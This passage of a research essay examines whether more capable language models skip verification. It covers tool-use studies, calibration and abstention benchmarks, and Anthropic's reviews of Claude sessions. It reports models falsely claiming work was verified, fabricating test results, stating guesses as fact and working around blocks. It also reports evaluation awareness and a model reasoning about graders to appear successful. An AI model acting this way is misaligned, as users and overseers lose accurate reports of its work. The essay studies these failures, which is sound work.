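The 27B model's infrequent use of the tool looks sensible under the rule for when a check is worthwhile. The model was right 87% of the time without the tool, and there was little reason to expect that a tool with no input could divide two particular numbers. The hint made the tool look more useful without making the model worse at division, so the sharp rise in calls with the hint also fits the rule.

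With the hint, the tool-use curve is U-shaped, with the 9B model at the bottom. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues attribute this shape to a mixture of ability and confidence. The smallest models can't do the sum, so they need the tools to get an answer. Mid-sized models are confident enough to try the sum themselves but can't reliably get it right. The 9B model ignored the tools altogether in 80 of its 180 runs. The 27B model can usually do the sum but tries the tools anyway as a hedge. It still solved 119 problems by hand in this condition.

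The hedging part is the least certain because every tool failed during the runs. A model that preferred the tools and divided by hand only as a last resort could have produced the same totals.

### Larger models that stopped looking and still failed

Qwen3.5 without the hint behaves much as the argument about good guessing predicts, but the two older families don't. In Qwen3, the discovery rate peaked at 0.93 for the 8B model and fell to 0.06 for the 32B model, which solved none of its 180 problems by hand. In Qwen2.5, the rate peaked at 0.72 for the 3B model and fell to about 0.15 for the two largest models, which also couldn't divide reliably.

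Better guessing can't explain why Qwen3 32B stopped trying the tools, because it always got the sum wrong and so had every reason to try them. It was able to use them, since its discovery rate rose to 0.85 with the hint. It may have been wrongly confident, or it may have treated the problem as an instruction to do the division itself. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. As a next step, the researchers suggest asking a model to estimate its chance of solving the problem by hand before it decides whether to use a tool.

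This task also differs from verification, because the tools supplied an answer, whereas a check would test one the model already had. The evidence is narrow too. Each model had 180 runs, the model families all came from one developer, and no model had more than 32 billion weights. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 also ran with written reasoning, or thinking, switched off, though people usually leave it on for hard problems.

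### What thinking and familiar material change

Thinking can reduce tool calls while improving answers. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* tested a system in which a Qwen3-8B model plans the work and assigns tasks to helpers that search the web, run code and read files. Switching on thinking for the planning model cut average tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. Accuracy on GAIA, a set of research tasks that often require tools, rose from 12.7% to 23.0%. On contest mathematics, tool calls dropped to zero and accuracy rose from 20% to 55%. But the system still searched heavily on questions that require several linked facts from the web.

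Thinking helped partly by preventing the unverified guesses mentioned earlier, but two individual examples show that it can also replace a check that was needed. In one, the model reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. In the other, it did a calculation in its thinking and got it wrong, whereas the version without thinking ran code and got it right.

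Changing the material while keeping the model the same helps show whether good guesses cause skipped lookups. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini. The model had to find an entry in a collection of pages by consulting a list of sections, then a list of that section's pages, and then the page itself. With 200 entries, it answered correctly 95% of the time when the entries were random strings, 100% when they were numbered items, and only 27% when they were encyclopedia facts about English words. It used up its 100,000-token budget in 22 of the 30 encyclopedia runs, and in most runs it never opened a page of entries.

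Mainen concludes that the model recognized the subjects and produced the entries from memory. If so, it guessed poorly, because knowing what acetylene is isn't enough to reproduce the exact sentence on a page. A model can apparently skip a lookup because the material is familiar, even when guessing doesn't work. This problem differs from that of a model whose guesses are usually right, and it may be worse.

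However, familiarity alone didn't cause the problem. GPT-4o-mini answered all the 200-entry encyclopedia questions correctly when a single list covered all the pages, and had trouble only when the lookup had an extra stage. The materials also differed in more than familiarity, since the encyclopedia entries were whole sentences and the random strings had four letters.

Mainen also compared GPT-4o-mini with the much stronger GPT-5.4, using random strings. When 500 entries were in order but had no index, GPT-4o-mini opened a median of 21 pages and was right 97% of the time. GPT-5.4 opened a median of 5 and was right every time. This large drop in tool calls came entirely from better searching, as GPT-5.4 kept halving the remaining range.

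### Calls that models don't need

Much of the research on when models use tools starts from the opposite complaint, that they call tools too often. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, defined the tool overuse rate as

O = α × β

where α is the share of questions that a model can answer without tools, and β is the share of those on which it uses a tool anyway. On grade-school word problems, the rate was 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B. The researchers also gave two agent systems built on GPT models 50 problems that needed no tools, with instructions to use tools only when necessary. The agents used them anyway and took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

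Under this definition, a stronger model that calls tools just as often as a weaker one has a higher overuse rate, because it can answer more questions unaided (α is higher). This may partly explain why *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found more unnecessary searching in complex reasoning models and deep research systems. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for stronger models to stop looking things up. Searching generally improved answers to questions that had an answer, but it also did some harm by making models less likely to abstain on questions that had none.

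Comparing raw tool calls on identical tasks avoids the problem with α. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tested six models on 2,250 single-step tasks, ranging from adding small numbers to looking up invented historical events. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3's total rose from 2,118 calls for the 4B model to 2,211 for the 14B and 2,404 for the 32B. Llama-3.3-70B made the most calls, 4,377, including almost two per easy task.

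The larger Qwen model also skipped calls more selectively. When the prompt warned that tools were expensive, the 4B model cut its calls by 77% and lost 18.5 percentage points of accuracy. The 32B model cut its calls by only 20%, mostly on easier tasks, and lost less than one point.

Other comparisons in the table are mixed, with stronger models using tools less often in some and more often in others. The figures from Qian and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues come from runs in which the models decided whether to use tools.

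| Task | Smaller and larger model | Calls per task, smaller | Calls per task, larger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long division, no hint | Qwen3.5 2B and 27B | 3.1 | 0.2 | Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues |
| Mixed single-step tasks | Qwen3 4B and 32B | 0.94 | 1.07 | *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* |
| Easy word problems | Qwen3 8B and 32B | 0.56 | 0.37 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Easy word problems | Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | 1.03 | 1.47 | Zeng and colleagues |
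| Competition mathematics | Llama-3.1 8B and 70B | 1.93 | 3.53 | Qian and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 2.55 | 0.27 | Qian and colleagues |

The two rows on easy word problems are the fairest test, because all four models were right 97% to 99% of the time without tools. Even so, the larger Qwen3 model made fewer tool calls than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen2.5 model made more. How well the models guess therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two families.

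GPT-4o probably benefited from making few tool calls on competition mathematics. Its accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 79% when it had access to tools, while the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, which used tools often, dropped from 73% to 55%.

The strongest models in this research also differ widely in how often they call tools. Zeng and colleagues found that on word problems each model usually solved unaided, GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per problem and Gemini 3 made 0.86. On problems each usually got wrong unaided, GPT-5.2 still made only 0.20 calls per problem, and its accuracy rose from 11% to 17% with the tool. Gemini 3 made 0.88, and its accuracy rose from 12% to 63%. GPT-5.2 may have skipped useful calls on the problems it got wrong, but models this strong fail few grade-school problems, and the two models' sets of failures differed.

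A model can also call tools too often on one kind of task and too seldom on another. Llama-3.3-70B, which called tools the most on single-step tasks, made only 985 calls on 450 tasks that each chained three steps, and got 62% of them right. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model needs a tool. When the researchers used this prediction to write the opening sentence of each reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", Llama made 1,789 calls and its accuracy rose to 80%.

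A tool call also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined models that can zoom in on or otherwise process an image before answering. Qwen3-VL-8B often kept calling image tools after it was confident enough to answer, when the results could hardly make a difference. In another model, DeepEyes, the images that the tools returned contributed almost nothing to the answers. Someone counting such calls in a log could mistake them for diligence.

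### Asking the user instead of assuming

Most of the tools discussed so far do part of the task. A question to the user is closer to a check, because the answer shows whether the model's assumption about the request is right. Qian and colleagues included 100 requests with important details missing, such as one to find the next music festival in "my city". On these requests, the average number of tool calls fell from 3.8 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.7 for the 70B version, and from 1.9 for GPT-4o-mini to 1.2 for GPT-4o.

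The larger models also recovered fewer of the most important missing details, 46% against the smaller model's 55% in the Llama pair and 41% against 50% in the GPT pair. Qian and colleagues suspect that the larger models were overconfident about helping and overlooked what particular users wanted. This is the closest thing in their data to stronger models skipping a check and doing worse as a result. But the sample is small, the models are older, and other measures were mixed. GPT-4o's final summaries covered more of users' stated preferences than GPT-4o-mini's did, 87% against 76%, while Llama-3.1-70B's covered fewer than the 8B model's.

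Among newer models, size has no consistent effect on how often they ask for missing information. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) measured how often models chose the right type of action in conversations involving tools, including cases where they should have asked. Qwen3-8B asked in 84% of the cases where a tool input was missing. GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, scored 65.5% on one of the two kinds of missing-information case and 44% on the other. Yet Hammer-2.1-7B, which is about the size of Qwen3-8B and was trained specifically to call tools, asked in only 0.5% of the cases with a missing input. Within a single model family, size made little difference.

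## What do records of everyday work and agent tests show?

Someone who reads a whole session can often tell whether the model needed a check it skipped, especially if its answer turned out to be wrong. A count of tool calls can't show this. In June 2026, Anthropic read through sessions from 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5 inside the company.

Claude did the first reading, with one prompt to look for unambiguous problems that seemed fixable and another to look for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then published examples from five clusters of issues.

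| Cluster | Uses, out of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details that it never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

Unverified guesses were more than four times as common as workarounds, although a workaround sounds more alarming.

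### A release that looked healthy

In the example for the largest cluster, a user switched on a change to a live system and asked Claude to monitor it. About six minutes after the first data arrived, Claude reported that the release looked healthy, with no change in errors. It had searched the logs for one kind of error and found none. An hour later it still saw no reason to switch the change off, though it left that decision to the user. Meanwhile, about 77,000 errors had accumulated under names that Claude hadn't searched for.

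Claude then estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests were affected, when the real figure was around a million. It based its count on a log entry that requests normally produce, but requests that hung until they were abandoned or hit a one-hour limit never produced one.

Claude later relied on a subagent, a separate copy of itself sent to gather information, when it listed a third kind of error as part of the incident. The user found this odd and asked whether Claude was sure. The alert had gone off at 21:34, about three and a half minutes before the change went live, so the change couldn't have caused it. Claude said afterwards that this was the third time in the review that the user's doubts had caught a real mistake.

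Claude made some checks here, but each time it claimed more than the check could support. The missing steps were small, such as searching for errors under any name or comparing two timestamps. Under the figures used earlier for a company's only backups, a second search would be worthwhile even if 999 in 1,000 releases went smoothly. Claude may have stopped after one search because it strongly expected releases to go well, or because it was careless about what the search covered.

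### A missing language setting

In a smaller case from the review of Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), a user wanted the Claude app to show which language was selected for dictation. Partway through the transcript that Anthropic published, Claude decided without checking that the screens for Claude Code, its coding tool, had no language setting, so it left the indicator out there. Forty-four turns later, Claude described the omission in its summary as a design decision that the user could change. When the user asked why Claude Code had been left out, Claude checked and found within three turns that dictation there does use a language.

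Claude first wrote down the supposed fact next to the decision it supported, but the summary included only the decision, which made the guess harder to spot. A user who read only the summary would have seen what looked like a preference about scope and had no reason to suspect a factual error.

### Why the reviews show no trend

These cases show that recent models skip easy checks in real work, but not whether they do so more often than older models. The Opus 4.8 review drew on about 5,600 sessions and took its examples from issues that people flagged by hand, but Anthropic doesn't give its cluster sizes. Claude screened the Mythos 5 sessions using prompts, and the people who flagged the Opus 4.8 issues may have used different criteria, so the counts would be hard to compare even if both sets were complete.

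Models also have more chances to skip a check in some sessions than in others. The release case ran to at least 482 turns, and one Opus 4.8 session passed 2,700. Suppose a model states a wrong, unverified guess once in every 1,000 claims it could have checked. About 2% of sessions with 20 such claims would contain a wrong guess, compared with 18% of sessions with 200. People give longer tasks to stronger models, so the share of sessions with a failure could rise ninefold even if the rate of wrong, unverified guesses per claim stayed the same.

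Another distortion works in the opposite direction, because reviewers mostly notice a skipped check when the guess was wrong. If a weaker model skips 100 needed checks and guesses wrong in 20% of them, it leaves 20 visible errors. If a stronger model skips 300 and guesses wrong in 4%, it leaves only 12. A reviewer counting errors would judge the stronger model more careful, although it skipped three times as many checks.

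The published examples aren't typical either, because Anthropic chose them partly for being severe and easy to understand. It also described sessions that scored near the middle for overall value. In one, Claude carefully checked a note in some code and found it was inaccurate.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a model that "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts", exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. It also describes the model's weaknesses as milder than those of some earlier models, and reckless actions as less common. These are informed impressions from people who worked with the model every day, and the card includes no counts or quoted examples from internal use. The impressions suggest that the habit of not verifying claims has lasted through several releases, but they can't show how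 its frequency changed.

### Tests with a check built in

Designed tests remove several of these problems by giving every model the same opportunity to check. One test that Anthropic has used for several models closely resembles the `tidyup` example. The model has to use a command-line tool that didn't appear in its training. A teammate supplies an example command that is subtly wrong, and the model is supposed to read the documentation before it runs anything that might change the system. In another version, the model has no tools and should admit that it doesn't know the command.

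Claude Opus 4.8 got a nearly perfect score on both versions. Anthropic calls this more than a tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7, presumably counted in errors, since a score on a five-point scale can't rise tenfold. Mythos 5 got a perfect score without tools but did worse than Opus 4.8 when it had the teammate's example. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was more likely to run the suggested command and then correct itself, while Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first. A month later, Claude Opus 5 beat all its predecessors on the test and, according to Anthropic, "almost fully saturates" it, so the test can hardly measure further improvement.

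Performance went up, down and up again while capability rose or held steady. Mythos 5 is clearly more capable overall than Opus 4.8 but did worse on this test, which fits the idea that stronger models check less. But Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 and is about as capable. The two scored 160.7 and 159.5 in Anthropic's September recalculation of its capability index, with widely overlapping margins of error. The difference in their test results is therefore more likely to come from training than from capability.

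Running a command first and correcting it afterwards can be reasonable. If a wrong command only prints an error message, running it is a quick check. With a command like `tidyup -n`, though, the correction may come too late.

In another test, the model investigates a failing computing job with confusing evidence. It can take a machine out of service, but the machine is demonstrably healthy and should be left alone. Claude Opus 5 was the first Claude model to reach the right conclusion on every problem, although Anthropic notes that other recent models had come close.

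Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 on this test because it was generally more hesitant to act, not because it investigated more thoroughly. The right answer to every problem in the test is to do nothing, so a model that never touched a machine would get full marks without reading any logs. Adding cases in which the machine is broken would distinguish models that investigate carefully from those that just avoid acting. In other tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took destructive actions more often than Opus 4.8, so Mythos 5's lower score here may also be due more to its readiness to act than to poor investigation.

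The cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 use the name "lazy investigation" for a different test, so results from the two tests can't be compared directly. In the newer test, the model answers questions about a small, deliberately misleading program. For example, one function silently limits a number that another function passes to it. A model that guesses from the names gets the wrong answer, so it has to trace the value through several files. Opus 4.7 was wrong 25% of the time, while Anthropic reports a perfect score for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 missed one question.

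A fourth test measures what models do after they find a problem. The model analyses a small dataset using existing code that handles bad values unreasonably, for example by counting a missing age as zero. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 both noticed every planted flaw, so neither skipped the check. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to describe a flaw as a deliberate convention. In one case, two of 42 records had missing ages. Opus 4.8 corrected the average and explained why, while Mythos 5 left the zeros in and warned the user that they lowered the result.

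All of these tests come from one developer and cover one family of models. However, all eleven models tested on the impossible task in *AgentAbstain*, which came from several developers, failed it, and this indicates that such failures aren't limited to Claude. Like Claude in the release case, the models that trusted a timing check on that task had made a real check but drawn too broad a conclusion from it. A test that only records whether a model opened the documentation would miss this kind of failure, though one task can't show how common it is.

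### Reports of checks that never happened

Sixteen of the 886 Mythos 5 uses fell in the cluster for work wrongly reported as done or verified. In the published example, Claude had edited a workflow that produces revenue reports. It ran several checks that inspect a program without executing it, but it never ran the workflow itself, as it was supposed to. It then told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow immediately and it failed. In another case, which Anthropic labels as fabrication, Claude opened a session to test a suspected security flaw, did nothing in it, and then reported the flaw as if the test had confirmed it.

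The Opus 4.8 review describes a case where a false report replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A researcher doubted the notes saying that a set of transcripts came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and told Claude to investigate. Claude sent a subagent, which couldn't settle the question, so it guessed Opus 4.7 and warned that this was a guess. According to Anthropic, Claude confirmed some side details, dropped the warning and told the researcher that it had verified the answer itself. The researcher eventually asked the colleague who had made the dataset and learned that the notes were right.

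Better guessing doesn't explain failures like these very well. A model may guess correctly that a program works, but it can read in its own session whether it ran the program. Reminders didn't reliably help either. In the longest Opus 4.8 case, Claude kept telling a user that it was watching some proposed code changes when nothing was running. After the second correction, it wrote itself a rule about this, then broke it several times.

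Anthropic also tests for false reports with 500 prompts in which a user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tool for doing so. The honest response is that the tool is missing. Mythos 5 misled the user in 13% of cases, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, 11% for Opus 4.7 and 5% for Opus 4.8. When a prompt referred to something that wasn't there, such as a missing attachment, Mythos 5 invented an answer 18% of the time, compared with 6% to 9% for the other three.

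Anthropic connects these results with Mythos 5's greater tendency to attempt an answer, which also raised its share of correct answers on factual questions. The argument about good guessing predicts a similar trade-off, in which a tendency to answer helps when the model probably knows the answer and does harm when the needed information is missing. But Mythos Preview, another strong model, did better than both Opus models when a reference was missing, so the tendency doesn't simply grow with capability.

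Honesty about failures has improved more clearly. Anthropic asked models to summarize coding sessions that hadn't fully succeeded, for example because some tests were still failing. It reports that Mythos Preview left out important failures in 27.6% of summaries and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%, with Mythos 5 slightly worse than Opus 4.8. The models hadn't produced these sessions themselves, and the sessions were shorter than many of the real ones in which the problem occurs. In broader automated tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

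Some false reports may not be honest mistakes. Anthropic uses a second model to translate Claude's internal activity into short descriptions. When investigators applied this method to sessions with worrying behaviour by an early version of Opus 5, they repeatedly found that the model internally represented invented facts as invented while presenting them as real. Anthropic warns that these translations can be wrong, so they are weak evidence about any single case.

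### Why tests can be passed while the habit persists

Opus 5 almost never skipped the check in the command-line test, but a few weeks later Mythos 5.1, a model of similar strength, still often stated guesses as facts in everyday use. Part of the explanation may be that the same low failure rate can produce both a perfect test score and regular failures in everyday use. Suppose that a typical internal session contains 50 claims that Claude could easily check. If 4.6% of sessions contain a wrong, unverified claim, the model makes one about once in every 1,060 claims. A model with that failure rate would have about a 75% chance of passing a test of 300 short scenarios without an error.

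The calculation treats every claim as equally risky, which is surely wrong. Anthropic calls its diligence tests relatively simple "toy" evaluations and adds that they are short, while these failures are most likely in long sessions. The problem in the command-line test consists only of the teammate's example and the documentation. In the dictation case, the decisive assumption was one remark among dozens of steps, and nothing marked it as something Claude should recheck.

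Everyday work also provides less feedback. METR (2026), which tests AI models independently, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 (the same model as Mythos 5.1, with more safeguards) on tasks whose results can be verified. Its earlier assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reproduced, found that model especially strong where success is clearly measured and feedback is plentiful, but below expert level on tasks that need more judgement. METR expects real AI research to depend more on skills like foresight and creating one's own feedback. Deciding which errors to search for after a release is a small example of that last skill.

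Results from CoBench, a test built from real problems, are less reassuring than those from the short tests. Anthropic gives a model the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past moment and asks it to find the cause of a fault that engineers later diagnosed. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, even though staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic says a possible explanation is that Mythos 5.1 tends to run somewhat shorter investigations with the same token budget, but doubts that this affected the score much. Still, this is one of the few direct hints that a newer model of at least equal capability investigates less.

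Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute showed models pairs of records, one from real use and one an artificial imitation, and asked which was real. In results Anthropic published, accuracy was 72% for Opus 4.7, 88% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. The models were told to look for the difference, so these figures measure how well they can detect it, not whether they do so unprompted.

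cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looked at figures for unprompted behaviour. Anthropic had estimated from internal activity how often a model treated its situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The share of transcripts was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2.

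Models probably check their work more in tests than in everyday use. A model that expects a grader to look for a careful search has more reason to search, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was less aware of graders in realistic use than in training. An early version of Opus 4.8 considered what "the grader probably checks" while writing a social media post, although nobody had mentioned a grader. Anthropic took such cases to imply that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. It found no clear cases of the finished model reasoning this openly about graders.

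None of this evidence measures how much test awareness contributes to the gap between tests and everyday use. An experiment could place the same unfamiliar command in an obvious test and late in a long, ordinary-looking session, then compare how often the model opens the documentation. It would also need a short, realistic session to separate the effect of test awareness from the effect of session length.

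## Do stronger models know when they might be wrong?

Claude reported that the release looked healthy without distinguishing what it had searched for from what it had assumed. A model can safely skip checks only if its confidence drops on the guesses that are likely to be wrong. It can't observe p, the true chance that a guess is right, so it has to act on its confidence. With the earlier `tidyup` figures, reading the help page is worthwhile only if p is below about 97.8%. An agent that is 99% confident about `-n` will therefore skip the page. If p is only 75%, reading the page would have prevented an average loss of 11.25 and used up only 1.

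### Calibrated on average, overconfident in one place

Researchers measure calibration by grouping a model's answers with others of similar confidence, then comparing each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The confidence can be the probability the model assigns to its answer or a percentage it writes when asked. The table shows invented results for 1,000 guesses about command options.

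| Confidence | Guesses | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| 80% | 300 | 237 | 79% |
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 99% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Here the error is half a percentage point, (100 × 2 + 300 × 1 + 600 × 0) / 1,000, which is excellent.

Suppose, though, that 20 of the top band's 600 guesses are about familiar-looking options in unfamiliar programs, like `-n` in `tidyup`, and that the model gets 15 of these right and 579 of the other 580. It is still right 99% of the time across the band, but it is far too confident about one recognizable kind of question, which makes up 3% of the band and accounts for five of its six errors. A model that follows the rule for checking will skip the check on all 20. This overconfidence doesn't show up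 in the overall calibration error, because slight underconfidence on the other 580 guesses cancels it out. To find it, someone has to suspect the category first and measure it separately.

A well-calibrated model's confidence can also be useless for deciding what to check. The model in the table is right 89.3% of the time. If it gave every guess 89.3% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't show which guesses were more likely to be wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. That chance is 83% for the model in the table, and would be 50% if the model gave every guess the same confidence.

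### Size helped, and later training hurt

Early research suggested that larger models are better at knowing when they might be wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion weights. The probabilities that larger models gave their answers matched their accuracy more closely. Larger models were also better at judging whether an answer they had just proposed was true, and they improved further when they first saw several of their own alternative answers.

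In the same results, however, replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made calibration worse. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where it matters most, and the predictions there were often poorly calibrated.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then showed that later training can undo good calibration. After its initial training on text, GPT-4 had a calibration error of 0.007 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After the further training that turned it into an assistant, the error was 0.074.

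How much damage researchers found depended partly on how they measured confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence assistants stated as a number was usually better calibrated than the probabilities behind their answers. In *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) asked four OpenAI models to state their confidence as a percentage. The larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were better calibrated than their smaller versions, but all four claimed more confidence than their accuracy justified.

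The older evidence suggests that stronger models have, if anything, more insight into their own errors than weaker ones. But these studies measured the confidence that models reported when asked, and none tested whether a model reporting low confidence would decline to answer or look something up.

### Three ways to count wrong answers

Tests that let a model decline to answer do measure an action, but the results are easy to misread. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The rate of wrong answers can be a share of all questions or only of those the model didn't answer correctly. The table below uses invented numbers for an older model and two newer models that started from it.

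| Out of 100 questions | Older model | Newer model that learned more | Newer model that guesses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 40% | 67% | 75% |

The model in the middle column has learned the answers to 20 questions that the older model declined to answer. It gives no new wrong answers, but the figure in the bottom row rises from 40% to 67% because those 20 questions no longer count in the denominator. A rise in both accuracy and this figure therefore doesn't prove that a model has become more reckless. The model in the right-hand column has learned no new answers, but it guessed on 20 questions that the older model declined and got half of them right.

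The share of all questions distinguishes the two newer models, and it is the figure that matters to someone who keeps asking the same kind of question. The bottom row matters when the questions change. If the models treat new questions they can't answer as they treated the old ones, then on 100 such questions the older model would give about 40 wrong answers and the one that learned more would give about 67.

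Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of count in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature*. They tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. Early models often avoided a question, for example by giving an irrelevant reply. Larger models with more training as assistants avoided fewer questions and gave more correct answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that the early models had avoided.

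As questions became harder, the models' rate of avoiding an answer rarely grew faster than their rate of wrong answers. Their caution didn't track their chance of error closely enough to protect the user. However, the study's models date from 2023 or earlier, and in the GPT family, size and assistant training mostly increased together, so the result can't be attributed to capability alone.

### Facts from memory

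A newer test covers the same question into late 2026. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics drawn from academic and industry sources. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change it. The bottom row of the last table shows what the company calls the hallucination rate, which counts partly right answers together with refusals.

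The test is closed-book, so models have no search engine or other tools. It measures whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. A model that guesses here might still look the fact up if it had tools, so the test is only indirect evidence about whether models check their answers.

Anthropic's models have become less likely to decline to answer. Anthropic found that, out of every 100 public questions, Claude Opus 5 got about 11 more right than Opus 4.8 and about 6 more wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. If the whole change came from Opus 5 answering 17 questions that Opus 4.8 would have declined, it got about 65% of them right. That accuracy would raise a score in which each wrong answer cancels one right answer, but it would be too low for a user who needs to avoid errors.

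Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer even less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error, so answering more often did not improve its score.

Artificial Analysis's own results for Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, show the trade-off in more detail. The table adds two OpenAI models for comparison. Accuracies and hallucination rates for the Fable models come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the two OpenAI hallucination rates from its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The remaining figures are calculated from these and from Artificial Analysis's September net score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra.

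| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 59% | about 38% | about 3% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 63% | about 19% | about 18% | 51% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so half of the additional answers were right. The invented model that guesses more shows the same pattern. If Fable 5.1 also knew some facts that Fable 5 didn't, its extra guesses must have been right less than half the time.

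OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra is generally stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol and was right more often. It also gave half as many wrong answers, because it declined to answer many questions where Sol would have guessed. Astra and Fable 5.1 had almost the same net score, but Fable 5.1 reached it by answering nearly every question.

Google's change was even larger. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version of the test introduced in October 2026, the hallucination rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't exactly comparable with earlier ones. But a change in the questions can hardly explain a drop that large.

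Carbon also had the best net score on the new version, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model at 68%, but it was wrong on about 22% of questions. Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Carbon is therefore the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than a little over half the benefit of a right one.

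Throughout the test's short history, the most accurate model has not been the most cautious one. At the test's launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found Grok 4 the most accurate and Claude models the least prone to hallucinate. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy and Grok 4.20 first for avoiding wrong answers. When Fable 5 took the top net score in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this to its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate.

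Within a year, Anthropic's models moved from the cautious end of the table towards the other end, and Google's did the reverse, while both companies' models became much more capable. The other two developers' results suggest that training determines how often a model admits ignorance, and that greater capability doesn't necessarily raise or lower it, although Claude's results alone would suggest that stronger models do so less often. A less capable model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer many questions. Command A+ had the third-lowest rate in the new version, though it was far from the top for both accuracy and net score.

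Developers may also be responding to how tests are scored. Most tests reward guessing, but according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index weights accuracy and avoiding wrong answers separately, so a model can now rank higher on a prominent index by declining to answer when unsure. No developer has confirmed that this influenced its training.

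Small differences between these figures are unreliable. Anthropic reported 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, equivalent to 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale, but Artificial Analysis gave the same underlying model about 43. Scores should therefore be compared only within one tester's results. Artificial Analysis (2026) also says it revised its grading in August. In its June test of Fable 5, a safety system sent 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8, so the Fable score partly reflects another model's answers.

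### Questions that nobody could answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer. A model also needs to detect questions that can't be answered, such as how long a journey takes when the user gives only the distance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of questions with missing information, false premises, outdated facts or answers that nobody knows. Some are mathematics and science problems from which the researchers removed a necessary detail.

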